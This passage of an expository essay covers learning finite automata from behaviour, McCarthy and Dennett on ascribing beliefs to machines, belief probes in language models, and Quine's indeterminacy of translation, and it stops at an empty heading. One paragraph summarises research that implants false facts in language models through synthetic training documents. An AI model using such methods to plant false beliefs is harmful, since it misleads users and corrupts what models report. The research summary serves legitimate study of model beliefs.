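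For 16 states and two parts of four states each, each button has $16^{16} = 2^{64}$ possible effects, of which $4^4 \times 4^4 = 2^{16}$ respect a given grid. The probability that two buttons both respect it is therefore $2^{-96}$. There are $16!/(4! \times 4! \times 2)$ grids, or about $2^{34}$, so at most about $2^{-62}$ of the tables split, which is less than one in a quintillion.

| States | Sizes of the parts | Possible grids | Chance that a random table respects a given grid | Upper limit on the share of tables that split |
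|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 and 2 | 3 | $2^{-8}$ | 1.2% |
| 16 | 2 and 8 | about $2^{28}$ | $2^{-76}$ | about $2^{-48}$ |
| 16 | 4 and 4 | about $2^{34}$ | $2^{-96}$ | about $2^{-62}$ |
| 64 | 8 and 8 | about $2^{264}$ | $2^{-672}$ | about $2^{-408}$ |

The exponent 62 is also the number of bits saved by describing a machine that splits as two parts. The full 16-state transition table takes 128 bits. The two four-state parts take 16 bits each, and assigning the states to cells of the grid takes another 34, for a total of 66. The 62-bit saving has the same role as redundancy in a cipher.

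The count covers only economical decompositions, in which every cell of the grid is a real state. If we allow any two parts that are each smaller than the whole, accidental decompositions become common. By a rough estimate, one random 16-state table in ten splits into two parts of 15 states each. Such a description is longer than the original table and uninformative. As with the Shakespeare ciphers, the interpreter has to count the method's freedom against any result it produces.

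The count shows that accidental decompositions are rare, but a machine built from parts is not a random table, so it could still have more than one decomposition. To infer that it has only one, we need an assumption like the one in Shannon's spurious-key formula, that a wrong key gives random-looking text. Here the assumption would be that a machine built on one grid looks random on every other grid. The expected number of rival decompositions for two four-state parts would then be about $2^{34} \times 2^{-96} = 2^{-62}$.

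The assumption fails badly in the smallest case, which is easy to check in full. With two buttons, a two-state part has 16 possible tables, so there are 256 ways to build a machine from two such parts. Under the assumption, the average machine would have $2/256$, or about 0.008, rivals. But 64 of the 256 machines have two rivals each, so the actual average is 0.5. In those 64, each button either sets both bits to fixed values or flips or keeps each bit. If some button resets one bit but flips or keeps the other, the split is unique.

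Larger parts can also have more rivals than the assumption predicts. If two four-state parts each happen to consist of two bits, we can regroup the four bits into two new four-state parts. This happens for about one pair of random four-state parts in 10,000, which is rare but far above $2^{-62}$. Always dividing a machine into the smallest possible parts would remove this kind of rival, but it would not help with the flipping box, whose parts are already as small as possible.

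A search found no published theorem that would close this gap and no statement by McCarthy about it, though either may exist. McCarthy's notes end at an empty heading, "Mappings of automata". Any such theorem would have to exclude machines like the flipping box. Engineering experience supports the claim about rarity but not the claim about uniqueness. According to *Methods based on decomposition and partitioning of FSMs*, the classical decompositions are very laborious to find, and the nontrivial ones seldom occur in industrial machines.

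### Learning the machine by asking questions

Even when the minimal automaton is unique, trying a billion sequences is a slow way to find it. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, described in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987), is much faster. The learner asks a teacher two types of question. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* define both for machines that accept or reject strings of symbols. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the machine accepts a particular string. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete hypothesis, and the teacher either confirms it or supplies a string on which it fails.

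For the three-state box, a string is a number of presses, and the machine accepts it if the lamp ends on. *Learning Automata* (2024) gives pseudocode for L*, which keeps a table whose rows are histories and whose columns are possible continuations. L* treats histories with identical rows as the same state until a new column separates them.

At first the only history is "no presses" and the only column is "the lamp now". The lamp starts on and is off after one press. This matches no existing row, so the learner adds "one press" as a second state. After two presses the lamp is still off, so the learner treats this as the same state as one press. Its first hypothesis is therefore a two-state machine whose lamp goes off at the first press and stays off. The teacher rejects this and gives three presses as the counterexample.

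The learner adds two presses and three presses to the table and finds an inconsistency. One press and two presses look the same, but another press turns the lamp on in only one of the two cases. L* resolves this by adding a column that records whether the lamp is on after one more press.

| Presses so far | Lamp now | Lamp after one more press |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | on | off |
| 1 | off | off |
| 2 | off | on |
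| 3 | on | off |

There are now three different rows, and the row for three presses matches the row for none. The learner proposes the three-state machine, and the teacher confirms it. Every counterexample reveals at least one new state, so a machine with $n$ states needs at most $n-1$ corrections. The total number of queries is at most polynomial in $n$ and the length of the longest counterexample. Angluin also showed that neither type of query alone is enough for a polynomial-time learner.

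An observer can make membership queries of a sealed box by resetting it, pressing the buttons and reading the output, but cannot make equivalence queries. The observer can instead test a hypothesis on random strings. If it passes 300 tests, we can be about 95 per cent confident that it errs on fewer than 1 per cent of strings drawn in the same way, though it can still be a very different machine from the one in the box. The reset is easier to do without than equivalence queries. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire replaced it with a homing sequence, a series of inputs whose outputs show which state the machine has reached.

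### Locks, typical machines and ciphers

A model can predict a machine's behaviour accurately without sharing its structure, as a combination lock shows. Suppose a box has 16 states in a row, two buttons, a lamp and a secret code of 15 presses. Each correct press moves the box one state forward, any wrong press sends it back towards the start, and the lamp comes on only in the last state. An observer who presses at random will almost always see a dark lamp. A one-state model whose lamp never comes on therefore predicts nearly every observation correctly, even though it leaves out the code that lights the lamp.

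There are $2^{15} = 32,768$ possible codes, and each press completes at most one sequence of 15, so finding the code takes at least 16,384 presses on average. The earlier minimum of 100 readings was based on each reading providing a full bit of information, but a dark lamp after the first complete attempt rules out only one code in 32,768, which provides about 0.00004 bits. L* doesn't remove this difficulty, because its guarantee relies on a teacher who supplies a counterexample, and for this lock the counterexample contains the code.

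The states of most machines are easier to identify. *Efficient Learning of Typical Finite Automata from Random Walks*, by Yoav Freund, Michael Kearns and colleagues, studies machines in which an adversary chooses the transitions but a coin toss sets the output of each state. The learner cannot choose inputs and observes only a single random sequence, with or without resets. For typical outputs, it learns to predict the machine after a number of mistakes that grows only polynomially with the number of states. The method works because a short sequence of inputs almost always produces different outputs from two states that are not equivalent, so the learner can recognise a state when it returns. A lock with randomly assigned lamp outputs would show signs of progress long before anyone entered the whole code. This result is closer to McCarthy's "almost never" than Moore's theorem is, since it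 concerns typical machines, although it assumes that designers don't arrange the outputs to conceal anything.

Kearns and Valiant proved in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* that a fast general method for learning automata from random examples would break the RSA cipher and factor Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Nobody has found a fast method for either task or proved that none exists, so the conclusion that automata are hard to learn from random examples depends on assuming that these tasks are hard.

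The argument treats an eavesdropper, Eve, as a learner. Alice publishes a program for encrypting messages and keeps the secret that makes decryption easy. Eve can run the program on any messages she likes, so she can produce unlimited examples of the decryption function, each pairing an encrypted message with its original. If she could learn the function from these examples, she could read everyone's messages to Alice. Unlike the one-time pad, this is a fair learning problem, because the function has a short description, which Alice's secret supplies. Eve has enough evidence to identify the function but no known way to find it in reasonable time.

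An automaton is much simpler than a general computer program, so Kearns and Valiant had to simplify the decryption function before the argument would apply. For RSA, they put much of the calculation into each example, which lists the encrypted number, its square, the square of that, and so on. The decoder then only has to multiply the right ones together. They then applied the result to automata that accept only strings of one fixed length.

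E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a given set of examples is NP-complete, so an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for a huge family of problems that seem intractable. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth later showed that the problem remains hard even if the learner's automaton may be polynomially larger than the true machine. These results left open whether a learner could do better by not writing its answer as an automaton, since some classes of logical formulas are hard to learn in their own notation and easy to learn in a richer one. Kearns and Valiant ruled this out by showing that learning remains hard even if the learner may use any hypothesis it can evaluate efficiently and only has to do slightly better than guessing.

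L* and this result are compatible because the learners have different evidence. L* can query the machine on any string, while Eve can only encrypt messages she chooses. If she could also send Alice any encrypted text and see how Alice decrypted it, she would have the equivalent of membership queries and could read an intercepted message without learning the function.

### Automata from neural networks

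*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) applies L* to neural networks that process sequences one symbol at a time, with a trained network as the teacher. Running the network on a string answers a membership query. For an equivalence query, the method compares the proposed automaton with a coarse map of the network's internal states. When the two disagree, it either finds a counterexample or refines the map. The method found short strings that some networks misclassified, even though those networks had classified every test string correctly. It improves on random testing because it uses the network's internal states as well as its outputs. The extracted automaton is still an approximation, since the network's internal values vary continuously and need not fall into a small number of states.

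In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested language models against the definition of a state instead of extracting a machine. A model should allow the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state, and different continuations after two that lead to different states. The researchers trained models on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi journeys, where the true state is the position on the street map. The models nearly always proposed legal turns, but they often failed these tests, and the maps reconstructed from their output contained impossible streets. Their routes also became much less reliable when the researchers forced detours. Checking one turn at a time had missed these errors.

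A model that passes every such test could still compute its answers without stepping through the automaton's states. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Bingbin Liu and colleagues, 2022) showed this for transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer processes many symbols in parallel and can have far fewer layers than the sequence has symbols. For the three-state box, it could add up all the presses at once and take the remainder after division by 3. The paper used Krohn and Rhodes's decomposition to prove that such shortcuts exist for a wide class of automata. In its experiments, trained transformers found shortcuts that often failed on sequences unlike those in training. A network that counts press by press and one that takes the shortcut would have the same minimal automaton, so recovering it would not show which method a network uses.

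## Ascribing beliefs to a machine

A state table predicts what a machine will do without giving its states any meaning. People also often describe machines as though they had beliefs and goals. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house was too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water, but a valve was stuck.

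McCarthy tells this story in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, which asks when such descriptions are correct. He considers them legitimate when they express the same information about a machine as they would about a person, and useful when they help someone understand, predict or repair the machine. The final draft dates from April 1979. McCarthy later told Dennett that the Stanford memo version was garbled because his secretary had printed the wrong file.

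Ascribing beliefs can be useful even to someone who has the machine's complete program. The program's state at a given moment is usually hidden, and simulating the program and its surroundings may be a billion times too slow. Ascribing beliefs can also support general conclusions about the program that no finite number of simulations would establish.

### Why behaviour does not define belief

A behavioural definition identifies a belief with a tendency to act in certain ways. McCarthy objects that one mental quality can prevent another from showing. For example, someone may think you are thick-headed but be too polite to say so. Similarly, if the wires from a thermostat to the furnace are cut, the thermostat no longer controls anything, but a repairer may still find it helpful to say that it knows the room is too cold.

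McCarthy's main argument is based on how programs are designed. Programmers build certain beliefs into a program to produce the behaviour they want, but they could have produced it in many other ways, as with the loop and the formula, so the behaviour doesn't define the beliefs. McCarthy also imagines a strict behaviourist trying to understand a computer. The behaviourist would make no progress by defining each of the computer's qualities by behaviour, but could make testable predictions by supposing together that it has a memory, an arithmetic unit and a control structure.

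McCarthy's alternative starts with a belief predicate, $B(s,p)$, which is true if the machine believes the sentence $p$ when it is in state $s$. The interpreter chooses the language of these sentences for convenience. We can therefore ascribe beliefs to dogs and thermostats in English without assuming that they contain any English sentences.

Someone who knows how a particular machine works can write a belief predicate for it. McCarthy thought no single formula could do this for every machine in every world. He instead proposed a second-order definition, $\beta(W,M,B)$, of when the predicate $B$ as a whole is a good account of belief for machine $M$ in world $W$. A good predicate ascribes the beliefs we would expect the machine to have, whether or not those beliefs are true. The definition doesn't guarantee that a good predicate exists, or that there is only one.

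### The criteria for a good ascription

McCarthy's paper gives six main criteria. The table illustrates them with faulty accounts of a program that books flights.

| Criterion | An account that does badly on it |
|---|---|
| Obvious consequences | The program believes that all flights to Boston are full, but not that the nine o'clock flight to Boston is full |
| Reasonable change | It starts to believe that a flight is full, though no message, observation or earlier belief suggests this |
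| Consistency | It believes that the flight leaves at nine and also that it leaves at ten |
| Rational action | It wants the cheapest seat and believes that 12A is the cheapest, but books 14C |
| Sincere communication | It prints "no seats left" while believing that there are seats, and has no goal that lying would serve |
| Economy | It has opinions about the battle of Waterloo that affect nothing it does |

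McCarthy adds that we will sometimes want to ascribe to a machine beliefs about its own beliefs, for instance that it does not know how to get to Boston. Most of the criteria are preferences rather than strict rules. For example, he wants the set of beliefs to be as consistent as possible, but accepts that we may have to ascribe inconsistent beliefs to machines and people.

Economy is defined most exactly. If $B_1$ is a proper subset of $B_2$ and accounts for all the same outputs and changes of state, then $B_1$ is better. This excludes beliefs that add nothing to the explanation. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, jokes that a lectern could believe that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and want above all to stay there. This account perfectly predicts that the lectern will not move, but we already knew that. Under McCarthy's rule, an account that ascribes no beliefs to the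 lectern is better.

McCarthy also prefers a predicate that covers a family of machines to one that covers a single machine. This preference limits the interpreter's freedom. Similarly, a solver should distrust a cipher system invented for one text.

### What all good ascriptions agree on

The paper compares the search for a good predicate with solving a cryptogram. A solver guesses the type of cipher and the meaning of parts of the text, and is finished when the guessed cipher turns a plausible message into the cryptogram. Here $\beta$ corresponds to the general idea of encipherment and $B$ to the particular system. McCarthy did not expect to find two predicates that satisfied $\beta$, just as solvers do not expect a second solution.

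His definition allows for more than one reasonably good $B$ anyway. Under it, a machine believes $p$ in state $s$ only if $B(s,p)$ is true for every such $B$. The same rule would keep the 29 letters of the French cryptogram that are the same whether the prisoner is dead or strong, and leave the other letter blank.

The rule is safe, but it can leave too little to explain the behaviour. Suppose a dog barks at the door. On one account, it believes its owner is outside and wants to greet her. On another, it believes an intruder is outside and wants to scare him off. Both accounts explain the barking, but they share only the belief that someone is outside, and that belief doesn't explain the barking without a goal. So the rule is useful only if the good accounts are already similar.

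McCarthy thought that radically different accounts of a system's beliefs would not be equally good, at least for systems of practical interest. If they were, he argued, we would notice unresolvable ambiguities in the beliefs we ascribe to our acquaintances. That we don't notice them is weak evidence, because people who share a language and an upbringing will tend to interpret one another in the same way, even if a quite different way would work as well.

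A better test would use a machine whose beliefs we already know. McCarthy describes a program that stores its information as explicit sentences and acts on what it infers from them. He admits he would be somewhat embarrassed if, by his criteria, an entirely different set of beliefs fit this program as well as the built-in ones, or better.

### The thermostat as a very short cryptogram

McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is one degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is one degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. One account ascribes three possible beliefs to it ("The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK") and the goal that the room should be OK. A slightly richer account ascribes one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. McCarthy says it is not clear which account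 is better, though he would use the second to allow for errors in the thermometer.

Suppose the room is at 20 degrees and the dial is set to 20, but a faulty thermometer reads 17. The thermostat turns the heat on. It would do the same if the thermometer worked and the dial were set to 23. The first account ascribes the same belief to the thermostat in both cases, that the room is too cold. The second ascribes the belief that the room is at 17 and should be at 20 when the thermometer is faulty, and the belief that it is at 20 and should be at 23 when the dial is set higher.

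An observer can't tell from the furnace commands alone which case is the real one. The commands depend only on the difference between the reading and the setting, so adding the same number to both leaves them unchanged. To find out, the observer would have to look at the dial or test the thermometer. Waiting longer would not help much, since the thermostat has only three possible responses and keeps repeating them. A longer record of those responses is like a cryptogram of a few letters copied out many times.

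Something outside the mechanism determines even what the thermostat's beliefs are about. Dennett points out that the same control device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Strictly, we could ascribe to the device only the belief that some A is too F or too G, without saying what the letters stand for.

Some philosophers would ascribe no beliefs to a thermostat. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, would ascribe beliefs and desires only when they unify behaviour that otherwise has nothing in common. If a sea creature waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, that one rule explains the behaviour and we don't need to mention a desire for food. If it gets food by many different movements in response to many different signs, the desire for food may be the only thing that connects them. By this standard, a thermostat is too simple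 to have beliefs. McCarthy's *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) compares calling a thermostat intentional to admitting 1 or 2 as a number, and argues that stricter criteria would be like starting the number system at 2 to convince sceptics that numbers make sense.

### Why richer machines should have fewer interpretations

Dennett next imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye to recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses and buys its own fuel. Each addition makes the device less suitable for controlling a train or a water tank. Eventually, he argues, a single interpretation is "practically (but never in principle) dictated". He thinks McCarthy's analogy makes the point well, since a longer ciphertext leaves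 less chance of two unrelated decipherments.

New evidence helps only if it can distinguish between the rival interpretations. Bennett considers a monkey that gives a warning cry, which may want its companions to believe that a leopard is nearby or may only want them to climb a tree. A thousand cries that all send the others up trees would not show which it wants. We would need cases where the news of a leopard calls for some other response, such as keeping still, and the monkey gives the cry anyway.

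In a December 1986 letter to Dennett, McCarthy went further than he had in the paper. He wrote that reasonably elaborate robots admit only one interpretation, and that things produced by neither design nor natural selection almost never have an interesting one. Philosophers had imagined a chemistry book that was also a novel in another language, which McCarthy thought about as likely as a philosopher dying because all the air molecules rushed away from his nose. He allowed only rare rival interpretations that come from a symmetry.

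One of Dennett's own examples, an American vending machine that accepts quarters, shows such a symmetry. For some years American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa from the same stock as the quarter, with the same weight and size, so these machines could not distinguish the two. When the machine accepts a coin, its internal state could mean "this is an American quarter" or "this is a Panamanian quarter-balboa". Swapping the two coins throughout the interpretation changes nothing the machine does. A sensor that examined the coin's design would break the symmetry.

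Making a machine more complex does not always break its symmetries. Adding bits to the flipping box, for example, increased the number of equally good descriptions. Dennett's improved thermostat is different because each new part ties the old states to something else the interpretation must fit. McCarthy's claim is therefore plausible for a robot whose states have many different connections to the world, but doubtful for one with many interchangeable parts.

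### What McCarthy would have had to count

The number of keys and the redundancy of the language together determine a cipher's unicity distance. McCarthy's unfinished draft, *Review of three books by Daniel Dennett* (1989), gives Shannon's formula for this distance but doesn't apply it to beliefs. The notes at the end of his letter to Dennett include a reminder to go through Shannon's theory in more detail.

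We can count the possible belief predicates for a tiny machine. The first account of the thermostat has three states and three sentences. Each sentence is either believed or not in each state, which makes nine choices and $2^9 = 512$ predicates. If the thermostat has exactly one belief in each state and a different belief in each, only $3! = 6$ remain. If we also require it to call for heat when it believes the room is too cold, and to stop the heat when it believes the room is too hot, only one remains.

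That answer depends on assumptions about the thermostat's goal and about what furnaces do. We could also say that the thermostat believes furnaces cool rooms and that, whenever the room is too cold, it believes the room is too hot. It would then have a good reason to turn the furnace on. McCarthy's criteria count against this account because they favour beliefs about the surroundings that come from observation, but the account still fits the thermostat's actions.

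The count also depends on the interpreter's choice of language. With $m$ states and $k$ sentences there are $2^{mk}$ predicates, so adding a fourth sentence raises the thermostat's total from 512 to 4,096. Economy would help if we measured it by description length and considered only accounts of, say, 100 bits or fewer. That would leave about $2^{100}$ candidates, a few thousand times the number of keys in a substitution cipher.

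A substitute for redundancy is harder to find. Shannon could measure from English text how often one letter follows another, but there is no body of correct belief ascriptions from which to measure how much McCarthy's criteria of "obvious consequences" and "reasonable change" exclude. McCarthy wanted his criteria to remain rather vague so that belief would cover a family of cases, but vaguer criteria rule out fewer accounts of a machine's beliefs.

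To estimate roughly how much evidence is required, suppose that each of the $2^{100}$ accounts predicts a series of yes-or-no choices, and that the wrong ones do no better than coin tosses. Each choice would then eliminate about half of those remaining, so about 100 choices would leave only one. But people and animals make mistakes, so we can't require a good account to predict every choice. If we accept any account that is right at least nine times in ten, each choice supplies only about 0.53 bits of information, and we need about 190 choices.

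These figures are probably too optimistic, for the same reason that the French cryptogram had two solutions. An account that is wrong about only one belief predicts almost all the same choices as the right one, so its predictions can't be treated as a series of coin tosses. The calculation supports McCarthy's claim that radically different accounts will be rare, but it gives much less support to the idea that there is always a definite answer to whether a machine holds a particular belief.

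McCarthy also argues that we cannot determine the structure of the brain just from its ability to solve certain problems, because neurons, like logic gates, can be combined to build any kind of information processor. He illustrates this with imaginary robots in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by one simple rule. Even if the robots knew this rule completely, they could not derive one another's psychology from it, because there are infinitely many ways to build a robot out of Life cells. They would also need to know how their world began, or else do experiments. For humans, McCarthy recommends psychological experiments, or finding out the brain's anatomy and the information stored in it.

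An observer might find the only good account of a machine's beliefs and still not know the mechanism behind them. Thermostats, for example, measure temperature in many different ways, and McCarthy notes that the beliefs we ascribe to them vary less than their mechanisms do.

### Rivals that Dennett accepts

Dennett later used the name "cryptographer's maxim" for the general principle that if you find one solution to a puzzle, you have found the only one, apart from special cases. He composed a crossword with two solutions to show that such cases are possible. A two-by-two grid is enough for a simpler example.

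| Clue | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|
| Top row: a preposition | IN | UP |
| Bottom row: an Italian word | TU | SI |
| Left column: a pronoun | IT | US |
| Right column: a Greek letter | NU | PI |

The two solutions differ in all four squares. This is unlikely to happen by chance, even with such loose clues. If we assume about 10 prepositions, 8 pronouns, 4 Greek letters and 40 Italian words of two letters, the expected number of solutions for a random set of such words is about 0.03. The puzzle has two because someone chose the clues to fit both. No obvious symmetry connects the solutions, so McCarthy's explanation of double interpretations doesn't cover this one. Changing "a pronoun" to "a plural pronoun" would eliminate the first solution.

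McCarthy and Dennett agree that such rivals are rare. In *True Believers*, Dennett calls radically different interpretations "practically negligible" for human beings, though he allows that two rival schemes might be about equally good and better than any others. Bennett is more cautious. He accepts that there is some indeterminacy and could be a lot, but says he doesn't know how much there is.

If two interpretations do survive, looking inside the person's head might decide between them. Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, accepts that this sometimes works. He imagines a man called Paul who scribbles "GRAND LEGS—SEIZE OURS!" before falling into a coma. A scan of Paul's brain shows that he meant to write French, in which the words mean "Large legacy—sixteen bears!" Paul had just inherited some dancing bears instead of a fortune.

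A brain scan might not help in other cases. Dennett once umpired a baseball game and signalled "out" with his thumb while shouting "Safe!" Afterwards he could not say which he had meant. If a scan had found both intentions written in his brain, it would only have produced another text to interpret. Dennett concludes that there may be no deeper fact to settle the matter. But a scan usually provides much more evidence, so by the cryptographer's maxim it should eliminate most of the rival interpretations that behaviour leaves open.

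Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, allows rival interpretations that disagree more often. He counts a pattern as real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than listing every item would. The description can include exceptions, so two different patterns can be real in the same data, each with its own errors.

Suppose we have recorded 1,000 of someone's yes-or-no choices, which take 1,000 bits to list. One account of her beliefs takes 50 bits and gets 100 of the choices wrong. Specifying which ones takes about 469 more bits, for a total of 519. A more detailed account takes 233 bits and gets only 50 choices wrong, which take about 286 bits to specify, again totalling 519. If the two accounts never get the same choice wrong, they disagree about 150 of the 1,000 choices. By Dennett's standard, both describe a real pattern, and there need be no further fact about which one describes her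 real beliefs.

Someone enciphered the French message with a particular key, so one reading is correct even if no solver can identify it. But there may be nothing like a key that makes one account of someone's beliefs correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates the indeterminacy thesis with the view that there can never be one uniquely correct way of determining what people mean and believe. Dennett is still far from that view, since he holds that whether two accounts are equally good in a particular case is itself a matter of fact.

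### Beliefs in language models

Researchers who ascribe beliefs to language models can examine a model's internal activity as well as its output. They often train a probe, a small program that uses the model's internal values to predict whether a sentence is true. Even an accurate probe might not reveal what the model believes. If it was trained on well-known facts, it might detect whether a sentence is commonly asserted, because the true sentences in its training examples are also the commonly asserted ones.

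In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether an internal representation counts as a belief. It should be accurate on matters where we would expect the model to be right. It should be coherent, so that the model does not treat both a sentence and its negation as probably true. It should be uniform, so that the same way of reading it works across subjects. The model should also use it, so that changing the representation changes what the model does.

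Three of these criteria resemble McCarthy's. Coherence corresponds to consistency and believing obvious consequences, use to rational action, and uniformity to his preference for one predicate that covers many cases. Accuracy is new, since his test of a good ascription did not require the beliefs to be true. Accuracy is closer to Dennett's rule that we should start by ascribing to a system the relevant truths it has had a chance to learn.

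In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann had already tested existing probes for coherence by using negated sentences. The probes often failed on these, even though they had done well on the plain versions. A probe that detected truth should have reversed its answer when "not" was added.

McCarthy's idea of testing the criteria on a program with known beliefs also has a modern counterpart. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues tried to implant false facts in language models and measured how deeply the models "believed" them. They checked whether an implanted fact affected answers to questions several logical steps away, whether it survived direct challenges, and whether its internal representation resembled that of genuine knowledge. Prompts and direct edits to the model's weights did not implant facts deeply. Training on many artificial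 documents that treated the fact as true often did, but claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were fragile, and their internal representations differed from those of genuine knowledge.

For those fragile claims, the model may give the implanted answer to a simple question but abandon it when challenged. On one account, the model held the belief and then changed its mind; on another, it was only repeating the answer at first. If both accounts are reasonably good, we cannot ascribe the belief to the model under McCarthy's rule.

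## Reading a text in an unknown language

An inscription in an unknown language looks much like a cryptogram, and McCarthy thought that the same reasoning applied to both. But the message in a cryptogram is in a language that people already understand, and its sender knows what it says. Someone translating an unknown language has to work out what its words mean, and Quine argued that in some respects there is no right answer.

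### Rabbits and rabbit parts

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever studied. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a possible translation and tests it by asking "Gavagai?" in other situations. In the version given by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she has already worked out that "Evet" means yes and "York" means no. The speaker answers "Evet" when another rabbit appears and "York" when an owl appears. After many such tests, she concludes that whatever prompts the speaker to say yes to "Gavagai?" would prompt her to say yes to "A rabbit?". In Quine's terms, the two sentences have the same stimulus meaning.

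A second linguist translates "Gavagai" as "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". The same tests support this translation equally well, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of a rabbit. Others could translate it as referring to a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a stage and a part of one, as Quine notes in a passage quoted in *A Note on Quine's Theory of Radical Translation* (Dolan, 1967).

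The first linguist might next ask about sameness. Suppose she has translated "emas" as "the same as". She points to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asks whether this gavagai is emas that one. The speaker says yes. An ear and a foot are different parts, so the second linguist translates "emas" as "part of the same animal as", which makes yes the right answer under his translation too. If she tries counting, he can adjust the number words in a similar way. Because he can balance a change to one word with a change to another, the two complete translations continue to fit everything the speaker says.

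Quine concluded that neither translation is the correct one. The encyclopedia explains his reasoning by comparison with temperature. There are facts about temperature because the motion of molecules determines it. Physical facts would likewise have to determine any facts about meaning, and Quine thought the relevant physical facts were speakers' dispositions to agree and disagree in observable situations. If two translations fit all of these dispositions, no further fact could make one of them the correct one.

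This last step depends on Quine having listed all the relevant evidence, and Dolan argues that he had not. According to Dolan, Quine's own criteria tacitly rely on bilingual people behaving in a regular way that Quine's theory neither explains nor makes likely. If they do behave that way, the best explanation is that language learners use evidence Quine left out. Even if Quine's evidence underdetermines translation, then, the full evidence might not.

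The rabbit example also supports less than Quine's full claim. Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, distinguishes the indeterminacy of reference, which concerns words, from the indeterminacy of translation, which concerns whole sentences. "Lo, a rabbit" and "Lo, an undetached rabbit part" are true in the same situations, so the example shows at most that the reference of "gavagai" is indeterminate. Quine also claimed that two ways of translating a language could both fit all the evidence and yet translate the same sentence into English sentences that are not even roughly equivalent.

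Quine's argument for this stronger claim starts with two physical theories that both fit all possible data. In a 1970 passage quoted in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief* (Darmstadter, 1974), he says that we could accept one of them ourselves and still be free to translate a foreigner as believing either. Darmstadter replies that bilingual people would not keep this freedom for long. If two bilinguals translate the same foreign sentence differently, each will sometimes misjudge what the other believes and so what the other will do. They would predict each other better if they settled on one system of translation. This is a good reason to expect agreement, but it does not show that the system they settle on was correct all along, and Darmstadter accepts that before they settle, perhaps neither translation is the real one.

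### Permuting what the names refer to

The rabbit example needs a new adjustment each time someone thinks of a new question, but the permutation argument makes all the adjustments at once. Suppose a world contains only the Sun, the Earth and the Moon, and a language has a name for each, the predicate "is a star" and the relation "is larger than". We then change what every expression stands for.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
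|---|---|---|
| "the Sun" | the Sun | the Moon |
| "the Earth" | the Earth | the Sun |
| "the Moon" | the Moon | the Earth |
| "is a star" | the Sun | the Moon |
| "is larger than" | Sun–Earth, Sun–Moon, Earth–Moon | Moon–Sun, Moon–Earth, Sun–Earth |

"The Sun is a star" is still true, because "the Sun" now refers to the Moon and "is a star" is now true of the Moon. "The Earth is larger than the Moon" is also still true, because the pair Sun–Earth is on the new list. "The Moon is a star" is still false.

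The same thing happens with any number of objects. Let $\pi$ be a permutation, a rule that sends each object to an object so that every object is reached exactly once. A name that referred to $a$ now refers to $\pi(a)$, and a relation that held between $a$ and $b$ now holds between $\pi(a)$ and $\pi(b)$. Every simple sentence therefore keeps its truth value, and so does every sentence built from simple ones with "not", "and" and "or". Sentences that use "everything" or "something" also keep theirs, because $\pi$ leaves no object out.

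A longer text does not remove this ambiguity. The little language has 12 simple sentences, three with "is a star" and nine with "is larger than", and the two interpretations agree on all of them and on every sentence built from them. If the text introduces a new word, such as "is hot", the interpreter applies the same permutation to it. The permutation is a symmetry, like the one that made Hellman's language of triple letters unsolvable. The number of interpretations is $3! = 6$ for three objects and $100!$, or about $2^{525}$, for a hundred.

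The ambiguity depends on the interpreter being free to reinterpret the predicates. If "is a star" and "is larger than" must keep their usual meanings, only the names are in doubt. "The Sun is a star" then rules out four of the six interpretations, and "The Earth is larger than the Moon" leaves only the usual one.

Some theories of meaning restrict this freedom by requiring a causal connection between words and things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes theories on which a state is about kiwis if it has the right causal connection to the presence of kiwis. On such a theory, "the Sun" refers to the Sun because the Sun is what normally prompts people to use the name. The theory relies on what actually causes what, even if the word "cause" also needs interpreting, as a defender of the permutation could object. The causal requirement seems a good answer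 to the swap of the Sun and the Moon, but it helps less with the rabbit case, since a rabbit and its parts are always present together.

The permutation also doesn't change the circumstances in which a sentence is true. "The Sun is a star" comes to mean that the Moon is the object the permutation assigns to some star, which is true exactly when the Sun is a star. Bostrom imagines a program that translates German perfectly except that it puts "It is not the case that" before every sentence. The program would still be valuable, because anyone could delete the extra words. Someone who knew the permutation could undo it just as easily. The argument therefore supports the indeterminacy of reference but gives no example of two translations whose sentences would be true in different circumstances.

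### Searle's chess game and McCarthy's reply

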